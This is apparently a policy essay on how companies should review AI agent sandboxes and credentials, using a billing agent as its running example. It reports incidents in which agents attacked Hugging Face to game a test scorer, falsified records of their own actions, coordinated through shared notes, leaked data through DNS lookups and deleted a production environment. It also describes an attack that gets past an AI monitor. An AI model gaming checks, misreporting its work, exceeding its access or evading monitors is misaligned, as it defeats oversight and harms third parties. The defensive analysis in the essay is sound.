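The rules for these tests are so recent that no full three-year cycle has ended, and there is little evidence yet about their results. None of the four regimes rests on an experiment like the one in Gujarat. They show that regulators distrust self-assessment when a failure would be serious, but not how many additional faults outsiders find.

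### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents shows how much a good team can learn under restrictive terms. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe their six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them were employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The original plan allowed two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they had raised questions about their data and its gaps.

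Those return visits expanded the team's evidence from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, to about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. To see whether anything important was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked in its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This check was much better than relying on OpenAI's assurance that the records were complete.

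The team also corrected a popular account of the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tests. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small, deliberate falsifications of what an agent had run, which is another reason to keep a log that agents can't change.

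The investigation has a mixed record on the five tests of independence. OpenAI chose the team and paid it no fee, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues generally say where redactions were important. On the test of who loses, they admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some decisions while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

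The investigation's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. A reader who sees the words "independent investigation" could easily conclude that outsiders had approved the new sandbox, which nobody had asked this team to examine. Critics of outside reviews worry about this kind of false comfort. The simplest defence is to list the excluded subjects on the report's first page.

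The team also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. That model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The team found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

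Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object to the whole arrangement because, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Such a body would fix the problems of selection and scope, though it would need to hire people with the same scarce skills. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether the test environments are safe.

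Voluntary access has still produced useful findings. In October METR reported that an exercise with Redwood had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### The Casar letters and METR's work at Anthropic

In a letter dated 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic to publish its logs of the three incidents then known. They also asked whether Anthropic had verified Irregular's environment, and why it trusted the models' written reasoning enough to classify the incidents as operational failures. Anthropic later came to share the doubt behind the last question.

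Anthropic replied on 24 August without releasing the logs. It said its normal safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In a second letter, Casar (2026) wrote that no one outside Anthropic can evaluate this assertion while the company withholds the logs, and asked for METR's findings in full.

Casar is right that outsiders can't test the claim from a letter. But publishing everything may not be the best remedy, because the logs could contain the victims' data or details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic could give an outside team the full logs and let it run the same tasks in a closed environment with the safeguards on. The team could then publish how often the safeguards stopped the model. The logs alone wouldn't show this, because they record only what happened without the safeguards.

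Anthropic said on 31 August that it was working with METR on an independent review of the incidents. METR's list of updates has no entry for that review up to 5 November, but this is weak evidence that the review remains unpublished, because the list also omits the August report on OpenAI. The list does include two METR reviews of Anthropic, from October and November, but they deal with its risk report, and neither title mentions the incidents.

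METR's access has meanwhile grown. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions, as it did in November.

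Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and doubts that these employees would meet the independence rules for accountants. These are serious weaknesses in a regulator, but they matter less if METR's job is to find faults that Anthropic has missed, since an expert on friendly terms with the company can do that well. The weaknesses become more important when METR finds nothing, because readers then have to trust that it looked hard enough.

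METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several AI companies, which had no right to approve its publication, but METR says it didn't design the pilot behind the report to provide "robust accountability". The Decoder reports that the companies supplied extensive non-public information and that the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Companies evidently will sometimes share embarrassing evidence even when they can't veto its publication, although these companies could still choose whether to take part.

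### Grading how hard the reviewers looked

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of the companies building the most advanced AI. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems over a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously and use methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive them. The paper proposes the first level as a baseline for these companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

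By that standard, METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom, because the team couldn't collect its own records from OpenAI's systems and had to trust the company on some points. This is true even though the team saw raw reasoning that few outsiders see. A grade would have made these limits clear to readers who don't read the limitations section.

The testers could do the same for the billing agent's sandbox, marking for each connection whether somebody told them that a control worked, showed them a record, or let them try to break it. Readers could then distinguish "The provider told us that deleted snapshots are unrecoverable" from "We deleted a snapshot and couldn't recover it from either account."

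A supplier might still advertise a high audit grade as a safety rating. The grade would describe only how thorough the audit was, and a very thorough audit could show that the sandbox leaks. Anyone relying on the grade would also have to read the findings.

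## Matching the review to the credentials and access an agent gets

A $60,000 external audit would waste money if the sandbox holds only made-up invoices, but a signed procurement form isn't enough to justify letting an agent delete customer records. It is harder to say whether internal review can replace an external audit for the kinds of access between these two.

### The case for relying on internal review

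The company's own staff know what its data is worth and which systems depend on each other. They can answer in a day, whereas an outside firm may need weeks to start. They will still be there when someone later changes a setting, and if the agent destroys records, the managers who approved the agent will have to explain why. An outside report may cover the provider's isolation thoroughly but leave out the company's own allowlist.

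The complaint about outside reports is fair when a provider commissions one report for all its customers, but it doesn't apply when the billing company hires a tester to examine its own broker and cloud role.

Internal staff have an advantage because they know the context, but they can still miss faults. When Anthropic prepared its claude.ai chat product, it reasoned that gVisor had already survived years of attacks, so it focused its review on the newer parts it had built itself. That was sensible, since the established isolation tools have held across its products, and the part that failed was a custom egress proxy in another product, Claude Cowork. But an outsider reported that data could leak through an approved address. Anthropic's engineers had missed this because they thought of the allowlist only as a list of safe destinations.

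A fast review helps only if the reviewers can also refuse approval. Having reviewers present isn't enough either, since OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages weeks before anyone stopped them. Accountability works much better when the company itself would bear the loss than when people outside it would.

These advantages mostly belong to engineers. A procurement officer can screen suppliers and negotiate the contract, but usually can't log in to the sandbox or read the permissions of a cloud role. An independent internal security team might therefore replace an outside reviewer where procurement could not.

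### The case for requiring outsiders

The manager waiting for the agent sometimes puts pressure on whoever approves it, which worries people who want outside review. But a consultant who hopes for another contract is under pressure too. A security team that reports to the board may be more independent than a firm the billing manager chose.

Insiders can also share a mistaken assumption, as Anthropic's engineers did about the allowlist. Outsiders from the same field may share it too, so the company should look for someone with a different background, such as a cloud permissions specialist rather than another AI evaluator.

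The argument that internal teams lack attack skills is weaker than it used to be, because a team can now use a model to attack its own sandbox. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped much as OpenAI's agents did. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes stronger evidence from the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested GPT-5.6-Cyber against an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough for the tester to conclude that such a machine can't contain an agent with hacking skills.

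The machine in that test had features, such as a display, that a microVM leaves out, so the result may not apply to the billing company's sandbox. Somebody also has to separate real findings from false ones and notice if the model stopped early. Models reduce the skill needed to find familiar weaknesses, but they also make attacks cheaper, so the company may need better testing than it did a year ago.

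Harm to third parties is the best reason to involve outsiders. Hugging Face never agreed to OpenAI's sandbox arrangements, and the billing company's customers won't see its approval form. A manager who accepts a risk to customers' records accepts it on their behalf. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because the tester works for the company and may have to keep the report secret. Customers benefit more if they can read the findings, or if a regulator or a large client can insist on fixes.

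### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one of its two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the changes hadn't needed a second person's approval.

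Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, which Amazon denies.

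As Amazon says, a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but they might have hesitated or asked a colleague before doing something so drastic to fix an ordinary fault. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it also saw a need for a second opinion.

In both accounts, the permissions were too broad, and a sound sandbox would not have corrected that. If Kiro had run in a perfect microVM with the engineer's full role, it could still have sent a valid request to delete the environment, and the cloud would have carried it out. Amazon's certificates and an outside test of the isolation engine would not have fixed the permissions either. Somebody needed to compare the role with the task, which an internal engineer could have done in an hour.

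Docker argues that its sandboxes would have prevented the outage because a proxy outside the sandbox holds the credentials, but this is true only if those credentials grant narrow permissions. In Docker's example, the engineer supplies a read-only key, and AWS's permission system enforces the limit. If the proxy had held a full administrator key, the agent could still have deleted the environment.

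Docker also blames AI-written code for two outages on Amazon's shopping site in March. Amazon disputes this, saying that only one of that month's incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code (Fortune, 2026). In that incident, Amazon says, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, an agent can contribute to an outage without holding any credentials, because a person with access may act on its advice.

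### Calls to look beyond the sandbox

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reviews the year's incidents and says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He criticizes OpenAI's response and notes that such incidents continued into September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS lookups to reach an outside chatbot. AWS's sandbox mode had left the same kind of route open.

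OpenAI's agents influenced one another's behavior through notes they exchanged through the package service. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that email, Slack or shared documents could carry such notes just as well. He argues that an instruction that hijacks one agent and gets it to pass the instruction on would then spread like a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, even if each agent ran in a separate sandbox and was properly isolated from its host.

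Green is warning about what could happen, and hasn't seen such a worm outside research. The agents at OpenAI were also working on related tasks with the same service, which probably made cooperation easier. Still, the billing company should take the argument seriously if a second agent reads the issue tracker or repository that the first one writes to. Testing each sandbox separately wouldn't reveal that connection.

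In October 2026 several executives said the industry needed more than sandboxes. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for systems with observable behaviour and "limits we can test". The heads of Palo Alto Networks and Box supported him. The newsletter's title goes further than Nadella, who also wanted systems that people can always contain. Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at Perplexity, told Sabin that his team was developing more precise access controls and separate AI systems to watch for unauthorised actions. He warned that the best methods could change within months.

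AI monitors are useful but a poor substitute for access limits. Anthropic says its auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour. Willison describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger that, by his account, gets past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Alderson observes that nobody would accept a fix for a standard database attack if it worked only 99.99% of the time. By that standard, the company should keep its access limits and use a monitor as a backup.

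*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how AI safety researchers have largely treated these incidents as failures of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers didn't want. Ptacek, by contrast, blames weak sandboxes. The billing company doesn't need to settle this argument, because it can't retrain the model it rents but can decide what the model can access.

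The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. It describes a gym's booking agent with permissions that limited which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. The billing agent would have the same fault if its broker allowed "requests to the billing service" for any customer. A better rule would name the person the agent is working for, the permitted action, the customer account and the conditions. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, that agent should receive no more authority than the first, and preferably less.

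### Four levels of access

The table lists a proposed minimum review for each level of access. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

| Access | Questionnaire | Internal review | Testing | Outside review | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No secrets and no internet | The provider's standard answers | Procurement approves the supplier and a platform engineer approves the settings | Outbound connections, name lookups and a search for secrets | None, but staff read the provider's existing reports | Head of the platform team |
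| 2. Limited internet | The ten supplier questions, with evidence | A security engineer approves each destination and what the agent can do there | All the configuration checks, plus alerts for blocked traffic | None, but a security engineer reads the provider's latest escape-test report | Head of security, for up to 30 days |
| 3. Scoped, short-lived credentials through a broker | Written answers on the provider's access to secrets, with contract terms on incidents and testing | Engineers who did not build the system review the broker's rules and every permission | An escape test, a dummy token and a trial withdrawal of access | An architecture and configuration review, unless an independent internal team can do it | Head of security and the affected system's manager together, for up to 30 days |
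| 4. Production write access | Fresh evidence for every answer, at least once a year | Independent engineers can block the launch, and a second person approves destructive actions | Escape tests every three months, and a trial recovery from backups | An architecture review and penetration test before first use and every 12 months | An executive with no stake in the launch, in writing, but nobody may waive the stop and recovery tests |

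A security engineer should assign the review level, because the requesting manager benefits from a low one. The level depends on the most damaging thing the agent can do, directly or indirectly. If the company's build system automatically releases whatever the agent pushes to a branch, the agent effectively has production write access, even though its token works only in the repository.

Reading live data doesn't fit well into the four levels. Anthropic advises that companies can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that changes live systems. That makes sense for error logs, but a company should require the level 4 review before an agent can read bank details, because it can't undo a leak by restoring a backup.

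Open internet access isn't an option either, because AISI's agents attacked strangers without needing credentials for AISI's own production systems. If a company really needs to give an agent unrestricted internet access, it should also carry out the level 4 review and pay particular attention to what the agent could do to other people's systems.

### The billing agent at each level

Suppose the billing agent starts at level 1. It gets a copy of the billing software and some made-up invoices, and a person copies its changes out of the sandbox. Procurement can do most of the review, and an engineer can run the tests in an afternoon. The main remaining danger is that another customer breaks through the isolation boundary and reads the source code. If that code is the company's most valuable secret, the agent doesn't belong at this level.

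The agent then needs the package mirror and a payment company's documentation site, which puts it at level 2. The security engineer finds that the site has a support form that accepts file uploads. An agent could use the form to send out source code, so the engineer saves the documentation to an internal page and leaves the site off the allowlist. A procurement officer checking only the site's name would probably have approved it.

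At level 3 the agent gets a token that can write to one branch and a role that can read billing error logs. The broker attaches these credentials for one task and revokes them when the task ends. If the company has three security engineers and only one built the broker, the other two can review it. If the company's only security engineer built the broker, the company needs an outsider for the architecture and configuration review.

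Now the billing manager wants the agent to correct invoices in the live database. The company could avoid level 4 by having the agent propose each correction and a person apply it. That might work for 20 corrections a day, but at 2,000 the person would soon stop reading them carefully, as Anthropic's users did when its coding tool kept asking for approval.

If the company still wants the agent to make corrections, it can set the broker to accept changes to only a few fields, limit the number of changes per hour, and forbid deletion. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends requiring explicit permission for external and destructive actions instead of asking people to approve every step. It also recommends looking for suspicious sequences, because thousands of changes that each look reasonable can add up to something the company never wanted. The independent engineers then test these limits, and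 outsiders do the architecture review and penetration test before the agent receives its live role.

This last step is expensive, and the company may decide that the staff time saved doesn't justify it, which would be a good result of the review.

### When an outside review pays for itself

Take a hypothetical review that costs $60,000 and remains valid for a year. Suppose a serious failure would cost $5 million. The review breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of that failure by

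$60,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

A fall from 3% to 1.8% would be just enough. But the company should count only what outsiders add to its own work. If its configuration checks have already reduced the chance from 3% to 1%, then even if the outsiders removed all the remaining risk, they would prevent an average of only $50,000 in losses a year, less than their fee.

Narrowing the agent's role can change the answer even more. If the role can affect only test accounts and the largest plausible loss falls to $500,000, the same review has to reduce the chance of failure by 12 percentage points to justify its cost. An engineer may therefore make the review unnecessary by removing permissions the agent doesn't need.

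Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but the calculation shows what someone has to believe to justify the fee. It treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50,000. The two aren't equivalent for a small company that a $5 million loss would bankrupt, so it would reasonably pay more for the same reduction in risk.

The answer also depends on who would bear the loss. The next table keeps the fee at $60,000 and varies the share of the loss that would fall on customers and other outsiders.

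| Hypothetical failure | Company's loss | Others' loss | Reduction needed, counting only the company's loss | Reduction needed, counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for everything | $5 million | None | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Customers bear most of the loss | $1 million | $4 million | 6 points | 1.2 points |
| Failure spreads to many other organisations | $5 million | $45 million | 1.2 points | 0.12 points |

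In the second case, suppose the review would cost $60,000 and reduce the chance of failure by two percentage points, preventing an average of $100,000 in losses. It would be worth buying if the company counted everyone's losses. But the company itself would save only $20,000, so it might honestly conclude that the review was too expensive. A better internal team wouldn't fix this, because the calculation would be correct for the company.

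Contracts that make the company compensate its customers would bring the two answers closer together. A large customer could also require the review and help pay for it. Without either arrangement, the executive considering an exception should count other people's losses as the company's own and write down the figure.

### What reopens a decision

Daniel Alabi, an electrical and computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on a judgement made when its test began. He says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that each new risk or capability should prompt staff to reconsider what the agent can do, which tools it can use and whether it should continue. New risks or capabilities can appear during a single long task, so waiting for the yearly renewal may be much too late.

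The billing company can decide in advance which changes require another look and how much work each one needs.

| Change | Example for the billing agent | What the company repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | The escape test and trial tasks with dummy data |
| New tool | The agent can now read customer support tickets | The level assessment, and a test with planted instructions in a ticket |
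| New credential | The cloud role can now issue refunds | The permission review, and the level 4 requirements before anyone attaches the role |
| New destination | An engineer adds a file-sharing site to the allowlist | A review of what the site accepts, and the outbound tests |
| Provider change | The provider changes its isolation engine or adds private network connections | The relevant supplier questions and all the configuration checks |
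| New link between agents | A second agent starts reading the first one's notes | A joint test of both agents and everything they share |

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that Anthropic now tests how new Claude models behave in deliberately weakened sandboxes before deployment. A customer still needs to repeat its own tests, because the supplier doesn't know what the customer's sandbox contains.

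Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change the tool's behaviour after a company approves it, whereas a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version. Anthropic suggests running an unfamiliar remote tool on fake data first. For the billing agent, the company should repeat that trial regularly or choose a local tool whose updates it can control.

Until staff finish repeating the checks, the agent should keep its old access, or drop to a lower level if the change has already taken effect. Otherwise the company will probably discover that the agent has used its new role for weeks while the review was still pending.

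### Withdrawing access

The engineer on call should be able to withdraw the agent's access without asking the billing manager. Restoring it should require the people who approved it. Stopping the agent by mistake might delay some invoice corrections, but failing to stop it when necessary could damage records before a manager can join a call.

The engineer first blocks the agent at the broker and cancels its credentials, then closes its network connections and stops the sandbox. In Claude Cowork, each session has its own limited token, which Anthropic can cancel without cancelling the user's. The billing agent also needs its own credentials, because if it shares an engineer's account, the company may hesitate to cut off access that the engineer would lose too.

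Before deleting the sandbox, staff save its disk and logs where the agent can't reach them. They replace every secret the agent could have read, even if there is no sign that it read them. They also look for anything that could keep working after the deletion, such as scheduled jobs, extra accounts, public preview pages and unmerged branches.

Some agents keep notes between sessions, and Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction saved in them will load again whenever the agent starts. The company running the agent therefore has to inspect or clear the notes before reusing them. The agent then restarts at level 1 with a clean sandbox and made-up invoices, and gets each credential back only after the tests for the corresponding level pass.
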